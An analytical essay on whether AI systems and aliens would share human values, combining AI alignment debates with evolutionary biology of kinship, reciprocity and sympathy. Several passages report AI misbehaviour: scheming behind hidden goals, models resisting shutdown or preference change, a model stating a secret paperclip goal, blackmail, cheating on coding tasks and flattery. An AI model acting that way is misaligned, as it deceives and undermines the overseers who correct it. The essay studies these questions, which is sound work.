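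In a 2023 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour during training, so training couldn't favour one over the other. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the two goals led to different behaviour, and the AI learned to go for the coin. The fix worked partly because this AI was too simple to notice that anyone was training it.

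Yudkowsky and Soares believe the tests don't separate the two kinds of mind, at least once AIs are clever enough. Byrnes agrees that every goal fits such an AI's training data, since giving the right answers is the best way to achieve any goal. But he accepts that counting is negligible evidence of doom if AIs can't scheme in this way.

Belrose and Pope think an AI's behaviour is very informative, because they doubt that a true goal is hidden behind it. They think an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is our summary of those habits. They put the chance that scheming will arise on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. They compare the idea of a hidden true goal to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. At a pond where nearly all the black dots are flies, the frog gets fed either way, and they think the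 question has no precise answer.

The frog comparison also helps their opponents, because if someone flicks black pellets past the frog, it matters a great deal which description fits its habits. Belrose and Pope are right that training has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, but a powerful AI may meet situations that nobody could include in its training. Their low estimate also covers only scheming, and an AI could be perfectly open and still care about nothing we care about.

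### The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book

The same disagreement reappeared in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a mature AI's preferences were "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how people trained it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The three founded and work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

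Barnett and colleagues object most strongly to the claim that an AI's friendliness tells us little because its developers trained it to seem friendly. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. One could say that most possible motives for handing out cookies aren't generous. Nobody reasons this way about coworkers, and Barnett and colleagues think we shouldn't reason this way about AI without specific evidence of a plot.

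But our reason for trusting the colleague may not apply to AI. We have met thousands of people and know that hardly any are poisoners, and her brain works much like ours, so the odds that she was harmless were excellent even before she baked anything. The two sides disagree about whether we can start with similar odds for an AI.

The supplement to the book lists cases of AIs behaving badly, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares think alien drives explain this behaviour well. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, and that Hitler was human. They are right that the list doesn't show that AI is alien. But human vices are not very reassuring either, since, as a reader of their essay noted, a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be disastrous. Barnett and colleagues had already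 argued in the essay that such behaviour is rare in both AIs and people.

They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could count against. The accusation has some merit, because if blackmail is evidence of strange drives, ordinary helpfulness must be at least slight evidence against such drives. But it may be only slight. A rare lapse can reveal much more than a thousand polite answers, just as a bank clerk's honesty in front of the manager is weak evidence of how the clerk behaves alone.

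Soares expects training to scatter an AI's goals as natural selection scattered ours. Barnett and colleagues think this comparison is poor. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like learning within a brain, which can pass on values. For example, someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

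This difference is real, and it should make training more precise than evolution. But the example relies on a child who already cares what her parents and neighbours think. Medieval merchants who grew up with the ban on interest also became very good at hiding interest charges in exchange rates, so they didn't always learn the lesson the Church had taught.

The last dispute is over whether we will get a chance to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think we have to align an AI while it is weak and then rely on the result when it is too strong to stop. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when they think AIs will be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. During this period, developers could observe AIs with some power and fix what went wrong. That would supply evidence that training lacks, unless the AIs could tell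 that it was still too early to show what they wanted.

### Bostrom's three routes to a prediction

If we can't predict what an AI will want by counting possible minds, we might be able to in one of the three ways Bostrom described. We could look at what its designers intended, at the human mind it copies, if it copies one, or at the means that are useful for almost any goal.

Developers of language models intend their models to have particular values. Anthropic, for example, has written what it calls a constitution for its Claude models and trains them to fit it. But developers reward behaviour and have no direct way to set the motive behind it.

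Predicting an AI's behavior from what would be useful to it takes less information. Bostrom thought this method would work better as AIs became more intelligent, because they would be more likely to notice what was useful to them. We can use it to predict that an AI with long-term goals may try to keep running, but not what those goals are.

The remaining way for an AI to get human values is to inherit them from people. But even a software copy of someone's brain might not keep that person's values, and a language model is much less like a human brain than such a copy would be. It learns from people's writing, which records their motives but not the brains that produced them.

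*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that developers form an AI assistant's character from fragments of many speakers' characters. The assistant's values would then come from whatever those fragments contain, so it may end up with values nobody intended.

### Whether learning from people makes an AI like them

Heylighen thinks language models pick up human values along with human knowledge. For example, a model completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with words like "wrong" or "evil" because people would. Most authors want their readers' approval, so they describe acceptable actions and condemn the rest, and a model that predicts their words will tend to do the same. He also thinks such a model has no reason to want power. Animals compete for dominance because their ancestors competed for food and mates, while people keep the AIs that are useful to them. If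 he is right, language models might pick up some of our social motives and impartial concern without our basic drives.

Heylighen is too optimistic about what people write. The same model is also trained to predict murder mysteries, war propaganda and the memoirs of swindlers. If the unfinished sentence came at the end of a warlord's speech, "wrong" might no longer be the most likely next word. Predicting text therefore gives a model access to human values of every kind, and something else has to determine which of them it acts on.

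In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that training produces an AI's character in two stages. In the first, a model learns to predict text, and to do this it learns to simulate the people and characters in the text. To continue a story about two friends who want the same job, for example, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. In the second stage, developers reward good answers, which selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant.

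They expect this partly because of an inductive bias. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper evolved from the same set of bones, because adapting a structure is easier than starting again. In the same way, once a network can simulate characters who pursue goals, adapting one of them is an easier way to earn rewards than developing a new kind of agent. If so, language models begin their second stage of training close to the human part of the space of possible minds, and the number of minds elsewhere hardly matters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports this idea with evidence that assistants absorb traits from fictional human characters who resemble them.

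An AI that began with a mind close to ours might inherit our worse qualities as well as our better ones. Characters in fiction usually fight for their lives, so an assistant modelled on them might resist being switched off, and could then have something like a basic drive copied from evolved creatures. Assistants can also take after fictional machines. When researchers at Anthropic made one Claude model begin a reply by mentioning its secret goal, the rest of the reply gave the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that the second stage of training encouraged this, and suppose that the model drew on stories about dangerous AI. They recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, including AIs that are comfortable with being switched off, because these are rare in fiction.

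Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they say that "this doesn't help much". A million monkeys at typewriters won't produce the works of Shakespeare. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the spelling would make their chances astronomically better, but they would still fail. Even a huge improvement doesn't help if the starting odds are bad enough. But this argument again depends on counting possible minds, because we can't judge how bad the starting odds are without that count. The monkeys also type at random, unlike networks trained on human writing.

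The reply about prediction is stronger. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* describes an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. She doesn't have to get drunk to do this. An AI could likewise predict kind people without being kind.

Unlike a language model, though, the actress had a character of her own before she walked into the bar, and she returns to it afterwards. A network starts as random numbers, so it has no earlier self. If it has any wants apart from those of the characters it simulates, they must have come from training.

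Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature with its own aims, and the assistant is a mask it wears while that serves those aims. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own, so the only goals are the assistant's. In that case, if a value is something that steers a mind's choices, an assistant whose concern for people reliably steered its actions would have that value, even though the concern began as a prediction.

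An intermediate possibility is that the model has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. If developers reward it for keeping users talking, it might learn to play whichever character each user finds hardest to leave, perhaps a flirt for one and a flatterer for another. None of these characters would want to keep people talking, but the system as a whole would behave as though it did.

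Marks and colleagues aren't sure which picture is right, and they think the answer could change. Networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games, so training can produce a system that pursues a goal skillfully with no human character behind it. As developers spend more of a model's training on rewards and less on human text, its aims may depend less on the people it learned from. Developers greatly expanded reward training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues didn't find that assistants became less like human characters that year. They think such a change is more likely if developers train AIs on work that no character in human writing has ever done, such as running hundreds of scattered factories directly from their sensor readings.

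## What natural selection makes common and what it leaves to accident

Minds that people don't build get their basic design from natural selection rather than training, so whether aliens would share our values depends largely on which values natural selection produces repeatedly. Soares's preference for random aliens over misaligned AI also depends partly on this. We can't study evolution on other planets, but we can study how it has shaped very different animals on Earth.

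When separate lineages evolve similar features independently, biologists call it convergent evolution. Eyes have evolved at least 40 times, which is a good reason to expect them on other planets that get plenty of light. All of the about ten thousand species of bird have feathers, but they inherited them from the same ancestors, so the number of species is almost no evidence about whether aliens have feathers. With values, too, we need to know how many times they evolved independently, not how many species have them.

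### Basic drives

Octopuses are a good test of the basic drives because the last ancestor they share with us lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. In a 2021 experiment, the biologist Robyn Crook injected acid under the skin of octopuses' arms and kept the animals in a chamber they had previously liked. Afterwards they avoided it. When she numbed the sore arm in a different chamber, they came to prefer that one. Octopuses and humans may both have inherited some simple reflexes from our common ancestor, but most of the octopus brain that makes such choices probably evolved separately from ours. Natural selection therefore seems to reliably produce an aversion to injury in animals that move around and learn.

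Care for offspring is much patchier. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, noted that something like parental affection exists in starfish and spiders, but that in some groups only a few members, such as earwigs, have it. A female cod releases millions of eggs and then leaves them. Natural selection can favour raising a few offspring carefully or producing a huge number without caring for them, and both methods have worked for a very long time.

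Even the drive to stay alive may not last an animal's whole life. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs, and die at about the time the eggs hatch. An animal that breeds only once gains no evolutionary advantage from living after its young stop needing it. We should expect aliens to avoid injury and seek energy for much of their lives, but an alien that had finished breeding might be content to die.

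Mammals are much more alike. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values consist roughly of mammalian values, plus human cognition, plus several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian part they use a list by the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven of seven emotional systems that mammals share:

- seeking, which makes an animal explore and look for what it needs
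- rage
- fear
- lust
- care, especially for the young
- panic or grief, as when a young animal loses its mother
- play

Panksepp and Biven trace these systems mostly to old parts of the brain beneath the cortex. Rage and fear, for example, involve different regions of the amygdala and hypothalamus. The evidence is weaker for play, which researchers have located less precisely.

An AI that learns what people value by watching their behaviour has to start with some assumptions, and Sarma and Hay want to give it better ones. They think the right assumptions would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer dangerous mistakes. They also suspect that many human conflicts are less deep than they look. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spices and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles, they can both be happy with Thai. That may be true of some cultural disputes, but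 shared values can also cause conflict, as when two stags compete for the same hinds.

Their proposal helps us understand humans but not predict aliens. Mammals share these brain systems because they inherited them, so the thousands of living mammal species count as roughly one case. The systems for care and for grief at separation also make sense only in animals whose young depend on adults, unlike cod. Nothing on the list resembles impartial concern, which Sarma and Hay would presumably attribute to cognition and culture.

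### Helping relatives

Social motives are harder to explain than fear. An animal that puts itself at a disadvantage to help another should leave fewer descendants, so helpfulness should die out. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can still become more common if those relatives are likely to carry copies of it.

Hamilton's rule says that natural selection favours helping when

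*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a particular gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. For full siblings in most animals, *r* is 1/2. If a bird gives up three chicks to help her brother, he has to raise more than six extra chicks for her helpfulness to spread. If he raises seven, *r* × *b* is 1/2 × 7 = 3.5, which is more than 3.

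Ant sisters are more closely related than human sisters. A male ant hatches from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so he passes the same genes to all his daughters. The half of their genes that comes from him is identical, while the half that comes from their mother matches half the time. This makes their relatedness 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Selection therefore favours an ant giving up three offspring if doing so lets her sister have more than four extra.

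A female ant is related to her daughters by only 1/2, which is less than she is related to her sisters, so she can apparently pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than by raising daughters. Hamilton suggested that this might explain why so many ants, bees and wasps have workers that give up breeding to help their mother, and why those workers are always female.

This explanation has not held up very well. Workers also have brothers, to whom they are related by only 1/4, so an equal mixture of brothers and sisters is worth no more to them than offspring of their own. Workers could get around this by raising mostly sisters, but then males become scarce and each one fathers more young. Rautiala, Helanterä and Puurtinen explain in *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis* (2019) that once there are three females for every male, a female gains equally from a sister, a brother or an offspring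 of her own, so the special advantage of raising sisters seems to disappear.

The pattern across species doesn't fit neatly either. According to *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, societies in which some members largely give up breeding to raise others' young have evolved about 10 to 20 times. Only about half of these origins were in species with the ants' system of inheritance, and the rest were in species with ordinary inheritance, such as termites and naked mole rats. Half is still a lot, since only a minority of insects have the ants' system, but some other feature of those insects may be responsible.

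Many biologists now give more weight to monogamy. *Extraordinary siblings* points out that an animal is as closely related to a full sibling as to its own offspring. If its parents stay together for life, even a small advantage to working at the family nest can therefore make helping worthwhile. If the mother mates with many males, most of her young are half-siblings, and helping them is worth less. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* describes a strong association between monogamy and helping siblings in insects, birds and mammals.

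Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, defends this explanation against a model in which mothers turn their young into helpers by underfeeding them, even when relatedness is lower. He objects that the model describes situations that have not occurred in nature, because the ancestors of social bees, wasps and ants lived in colonies founded by a single female that had mated once. Honeybee queens now mate with many males and their workers still serve the hive, so monogamy may have mattered more for starting such societies than for maintaining them.

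Biologists still disagree about how much relatedness explains cooperation, even in the animals they have studied most. In simulations reported in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs, 2011), helping often spread faster when females mated with several males. Multiple mating made the young less closely related, but it also made it more likely that at least one of them would become a helper.

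Hamilton's reasoning doesn't depend on DNA, so it should apply to any aliens that inherit traits from their parents. We can expect them to favour relatives that they live near and can help. How strongly they do so will depend on how they reproduce. Members of a species that cloned itself might readily die for one another, while members of a species that scattered its eggs in the sea might not even recognise their siblings. None of this gives aliens a reason to be kind to us, since we are not related to them.

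### Helping those who can help back

Unrelated animals can also benefit from cooperating if they keep meeting. Suppose two hunters can each share their catch or cheat. If both share, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, each hunter scores more by cheating, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that after every meeting there is a chance *p* that they will meet again, and that each hunter shares until the other cheats, then never shares with that hunter again. A hunter who always shares can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *p*). One who cheats gets 5 immediately but only 1 at each later meeting, for a total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Sharing is at least as good as cheating if

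3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*

which is true when *p* is at least 1/2.

| Chance of meeting again | Expected total from always sharing | Expected total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 30 | 14 |

This arithmetic is the same on every planet, so many people expect aliens to have some version of reciprocity. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that human gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved because they helped our ancestors manage exchanges like these.

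But the arithmetic shows only that cooperation can last, not that it will begin. If both hunters always cheat, neither gains by being the only one to share, however often they meet. The hunters also have to recognise each other and remember what happened last time. The cheated hunter has to be able to withhold something the cheat wants, and neither hunter can be able to eat the other, because then they might not meet again.

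The arithmetic also covers only what animals do, not what they feel. A human who has been wronged may stay angry long after the anger can do any good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that were good at arithmetic before they became sociable. Such aliens could simply calculate when to stop dealing with someone, and they might be excellent trading partners without ever feeling resentment. Reciprocal behaviour is therefore a safer prediction than the social motives behind it in humans.

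### Intelligence without much social life

Some biologists think animals evolved large brains mainly to cope with one another. If so, intelligent aliens would almost certainly be social. Octopuses are a problem for this idea because they solve puzzles and have large brains for invertebrates, but most live alone, breed once and die young, and some eat each other.

In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. They had predicted from a mathematical model that a rich and complicated environment could favour a large brain even in animals that learn almost everything by themselves. Species that lived in shallow water or on the seafloor did have larger brains, while measures of sociality had no clear link to brain size. Basava and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove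 what caused the large brains.

The evidence from other animals is mixed. Solitary reptiles tend to have larger brains than social ones, but a recent review of many studies, most of them on mammals and birds, found that social animals generally do better on measures of cognition. Social life is probably one route to intelligence, but not the only one.

But the same model suggests why octopuses don't build radio telescopes. In its simulations, most conditions led to animals that learned mainly by themselves, fewer led to animals that learned mainly from others, and only a very narrow set led to the runaway growth of shared knowledge seen in humans. That growth happened when individuals could copy one another accurately and had access to many others who knew different things. If this is right, an intelligent alien picked at random might well be solitary, but one that could reach us would probably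 come from a species whose members tolerated one another and taught their young.

That makes it more likely that any aliens we meet will have social motives, and perhaps that they will care for their offspring. But we can't infer from it how far their tolerance would extend, since ants are very social and still regularly exterminate neighboring colonies.

### What an intelligent bee would think right

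Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as we are. In his account, the animal enjoys company and feels some sympathy. Hunger or anger sometimes makes it act against its companions, but these impulses pass quickly, while the social instinct persists. Once the animal is intelligent enough to remember what it did, it feels regret. Language then lets the community tell each member what it expects, and habit makes obeying easier.

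Darwin didn't think the result had to resemble human morality. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The example upset some of Darwin's readers. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe attacked him for treating the brutal behaviour of bees as moral. She thought his theory would destroy human virtue if people accepted it. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected more subtly that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution. Darwin replied that humans had often dealt with similar problems by killing baby girls, so he doubted that intelligence would make bees gentler. Most societies have since come to regard infanticide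 as a terrible crime, which supports Sidgwick more than Darwin allowed, but humans never had to overcome an instinct as strong as a worker bee's.

A century later, the philosopher Michael Ruse asked the question about aliens in an essay titled "Is rape wrong on Andromeda?" (1985). In *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, by Tamler Sommers, Ruse calls morality "an invention of the genes rather than of humans" and denies that there is any ultimate truth about it. If he is right, the answer to his question depends on what kind of creature evolved on Andromeda. Creatures that mated, and suffered from force as we do, might condemn rape for much the same reasons we do, while those that shed eggs and sperm into the sea might never do anything we would call rape.

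Richards (2019) argues in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* that an alien race with a radically different moral system is impossible. He agrees with Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson that our morality comes from an evolved capacity, much as Darwin proposed, but disagrees with them about what else could have evolved.

Whether Richards is right depends largely on how different a system has to be to count as radically different. Darwin's bees and Victorian humans both believed in sacrificing themselves for their community, and Darwin pointed out that the bees' killing served the hive. Richards may well be right at that level of generality, since a social species whose members felt no duty to one another would soon stop being social. But the bees' particular duties horrify us, and their good intentions would be little comfort to a human living among them.

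### Where concern for strangers comes from

Impartial concern is the part of human values that would matter most to us if we met powerful aliens, and the part that natural selection explains least well. Hamilton's rule explains why we help relatives, and repeated games explain why we help partners who can return a favour. But some people give up eggs for the sake of hens, which aren't relatives and can't return the favour.

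Such concern may be an accident, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about apes that came to feel each other's pain. Darwin saw a problem with a similar theory from Adam Smith and Alexander Bain, who thought that seeing suffering revives memories of our own. If that were enough, we would feel as sorry for a stranger as for a friend. But people feel far more for those they love, and Darwin thought that animals sympathise only with members of their own community. So even if the story explains why we can feel another's pain, something else has to explain why some of us came to feel it for everyone.

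Darwin described how sympathy might have spread beyond the tribe. When small tribes unite into larger communities, each person can see by "the simplest reason" that they should extend sympathy to fellow citizens they have never met. Only an artificial barrier then stops it from reaching people of every nation and race. He thought kindness to animals came last, arising "incidentally" as people's sympathies became more tender and more widely spread. A few people practised it first, and others learned it from them.

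On this account, impartial concern comes largely from cooperation, which would make it more likely in other technological species. But the benefits of cooperation often end at the barrier Darwin calls artificial. Citizens of the same country trade with one another and fight on the same side, whereas a tribe that can enslave its neighbours may do better not to sympathise with them. Street's argument about morality raises a similar doubt, since a lion's reasoning would start from a lion's feelings.

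*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to a recent Effective Altruism Forum series, collects several opinions on this. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that if impartial altruism is a by-product of cooperation and rational reflection, aliens would plausibly care about suffering roughly as much as we do. If it depends mainly on culture, as work by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggests, we have less reason to expect it in aliens. But he adds that the cultures that tend to produce impartial values might arise from economic conditions that other species would also experience.

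Brian Tomasik is more pessimistic. He guesses that a random replacement for humanity would be less compassionate, because humans value compassion a lot and another species would probably value something else more. He thinks bonobos might have built a kinder civilisation than ours, but chimpanzees and killer whales would probably have built crueller ones. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that a species would have to stop fighting itself before it could colonise space. Tomasik replied that a species could stop fighting itself through dictatorship or fierce loyalty to its own group, and still care nothing for outsiders.

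Another essay, *Alien Axiology*, argues far more confidently that intelligent species become cooperative everywhere. Its main argument is that however powerful you are, someone more powerful may one day arrive and treat you as you treated the weak. This would be a good reason for restraint if the newcomers knew how you had behaved and cared about it, but they may not. The essay also sets aside the species that humans have driven to extinction, on the grounds that we mostly didn't mean to, but our treatment of other species is some of the best evidence we have of how a powerful species behaves towards weaker ones.

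Darwin's account of how human sympathy grew seems about right to me, but it covers only one species and is equally consistent with sympathy having arisen by luck.

### Guessing what aliens value

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argues that if the universe is large enough, it contains distant aliens who reason much as we do, and that by promoting their values here, we make it more likely that they are promoting ours where they live. To do this well, we need some idea of what they value.

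Oesterheld suggests listing things humans care about and checking whether biological and cultural evolution would favour each of them elsewhere. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues divide human morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and one could ask whether a different intelligent species would have needed each of these. Oesterheld warns that it is easy to invent a story about why any human custom had to evolve, and that we would also need to think of values that no human has ever held.

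He concludes that we can be sure aliens care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. He is "reasonably confident" that many of them care about satisfying the preferences of some others, such as innocent beings who can return favours. In a footnote, he guesses that valuing eternal flames is more common in the universe than most religions, but less common than valuing justice, welfare and freedom.

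Oesterheld confidently predicts reciprocity, which has the best theory behind it. His guess about justice and welfare is less informative than it sounds, because Darwin's bees could describe killing their brothers as just and good for welfare. He also expects many old civilisations to hand control to artificial superintelligence, whose values may differ from those of the creatures that built it. So even a perfect theory of evolved minds might not predict what most civilisations eventually want.

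The Effective Altruism Forum series is bolder. It considers the hypothesis that a civilisation descended from humans would produce about as much value with a given amount of resources as any other civilisation that spreads through space. One argument for this is that only a narrow range of beings ever gets to shape such a civilisation, because they have to win a long sequence of competitions:

1. Some kinds of life, probably those based on carbon and water, arise sooner and more often than others.
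2. Only certain planets let that life become complex quickly.
3. One intelligent species comes to dominate its planet.
4. Some regions, and then some states, get rich and develop technology before the rest.
5. A few companies and individuals gain control of the most advanced AI.

The series adds that convergent evolution, both genetic and cultural, would narrow the range further. Any large society has members who enjoy shared benefits without contributing, so it needs norms against this. Its members also do jobs for people who can't watch them all the time, so it needs to value honesty. Civilisations that are too warlike or too careless may destroy themselves before they leave their home planet.

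The arguments about free-riding and honesty are fairly good because they describe problems that any complex society would have. The later competitions are much less convincing. Their winners are very rich, scientifically minded people who went to prestigious universities and work in technology hubs, which seems to describe California rather than a law of nature. Even if every step were right, so many competitions would tend to select for ambition and teamwork, neither of which makes anyone care about strangers.

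The series also relies on the principle of mediocrity, the idea that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence that we aren't. On this argument, we should expect human and alien civilisations to be about equally good because we know so little about how a species' character affects its distant future. But two futures can have the same expected value simply because we know nothing about either. I should pay the same for each of two sealed boxes if I know nothing about their contents, but that gives me no reason to think they contain the same thing.

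### One planet, seen from the inside

All the evidence about animals comes from a single tree of life. Octopuses and humans evolved their brains largely separately, but both brains are made of nerve cells that work in similar ways. Very different animals also use versions of the same gene to start forming eyes, so their eyes did not evolve entirely independently. Cases like these are better evidence of what natural selection makes common than a feature that evolved once, but we can't infer from them what would happen if life began again with different chemistry.

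We have even less evidence about technological species, because we know of only one and we belong to it. However rare intelligent life is, anyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it evolved, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) takes this into account in modelling the major steps that led to us, such as the origin of life and of complex cells. It finds that the expected time for these steps probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

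The same problem may affect our estimates of how common kindness is. Tomasik says he is asking how compassionate aliens would be only because humans are unusually compassionate. Suppose we start by assuming that the share of technological species with impartial concern is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Our best estimate of the share is then 50%. If we picked one technological species at random and found that it had such concern, the estimate would rise to about 67%. But if only species with impartial concern ask the question, we were certain to find it in ourselves, and the estimate stays at 50%.

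The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a ruthless species might also wonder what aliens want, for example to decide whom to attack first. The starting assumption is also arbitrary. Someone who thought that human kindness needed a long run of luck could reasonably start at 1%, and meeting humans would give them little reason to change their mind.

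## What today's AI systems turn out to value

Researchers can ask a language model what it wants thousands of times, retrain it and ask again, and examine its internal activity while it answers, none of which they can do with an alien. These experiments show how far human values carry over to minds produced by training. But every system described below learned from human writing, so the results reveal little about minds that learned without any human material.

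### Whether a model has preferences at all

Someone who chooses tea one day and coffee the next, for no reason, doesn't value one over the other. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are like this by giving 23 of them choices between possible events. Each question presented two events from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely the model was to choose each event.

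They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single ranking. In their method, each event has an average value μ, and the model's opinion of it varies around that average with a spread of σ. The chance that the model prefers event *x* to event *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose *x* is worth 1 point more than *y* on average, and σ² is 1/2 for both. The expression in brackets is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. If values worked out from some choices correctly predict others, the model has something like a consistent ranking.

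Larger models had more consistent preferences. Small models often had circular ones, preferring a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle, and the bicycle to the parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

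These results are evidence that language models have preferences, but nearly all of it consists of answers about hypothetical choices, which may differ from what the models would do in practice. Consistent preferences also aren't evidence for any one of the six positions over the others, since a paperclip maximiser would be perfectly consistent.

Other researchers doubt that such answers are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed a lot with how the questions were presented, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders of the answer options, which removes the effect of order but makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between everything,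 even though it has no opinion. Some of the improvement in larger models could therefore come from their being better at taking tests.

### What the models preferred

The models' rankings became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because companies train their models on much the same internet text. The rankings could also converge if reason led capable minds to the same values, but agreement alone doesn't show this, since models trained on the same text can share its mistakes.

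The content of the rankings also makes moral truth an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Few moral realists would call these rankings moral truths. Separating the two explanations properly would require training capable models on the writings of cultures that had never been in contact, and there may not be enough such writing.

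The ten-to-one figure needs some care. GPT-4o never agreed to sacrifice ten Americans. The researchers worked out the figure by fitting a curve to its choices, in which *N* lives from a country have the value

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Suppose *a* is the same for two countries and *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. If *a* is 1, one Japanese life is worth e<sup>0.23</sup>, or about 1.3, American lives. If *a* is 0.1, one Japanese life is worth e<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 10. So a model with a slight preference for one country can appear to value the other's citizens far less, because its answers don't depend much on how many people are involved. The forced choice makes this worse, because the model couldn't answer that the lives were equally valuable. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

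Even a slight preference would fall short of impartial concern, but most people fall short of it too. A charity often raises more by showing donors one starving child than by telling them how many children are starving. The direction of GPT-4o's favouritism is odd, though, since people usually favour their own country and most of the model's developers were in the United States.

The models also showed faint signs of basic drives. Some of the 500 events involved AIs making copies of themselves or of similar systems. The researchers scored each of these events by multiplying how closely the new AI was related to the model by how much the event helped that AI spread, which is the left-hand side of Hamilton's rule. Models moderately preferred events with higher scores. Larger models also disliked futures in which their preferences had reversed, and disliked them more when the reversal was bigger.

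Instrumental convergence predicts both results, but a model that had picked up its wishes from characters in fiction would give similar answers. Another result fits the heroes of fiction better than it fits a general desire for power. As models became more capable, most came to dislike events that would give an AI power through force, but they still moderately liked events that gave it power in other ways. An AI that wanted power as a means to something else would have little reason to distinguish between them, except to make a good impression.

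### Which people the models resemble

Some human habits are mistakes, or at least look like mistakes to an economist, and these are useful for testing where an AI's habits came from. A capable mind might arrive at a sensible habit by itself, but if it shares our odd ones, it probably got them from us.

People have an odd habit of treating a month's delay as serious if it starts now, but hardly caring about an extra month five years away. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone values a payment in *t* months at 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) of its present worth. A promise of $1,000 is then worth $909 if it is a month away and $143 if it is five years away. Someone who also valued the one-month promise at $909 but discounted at a steady rate would value the five-year promise at about $3.

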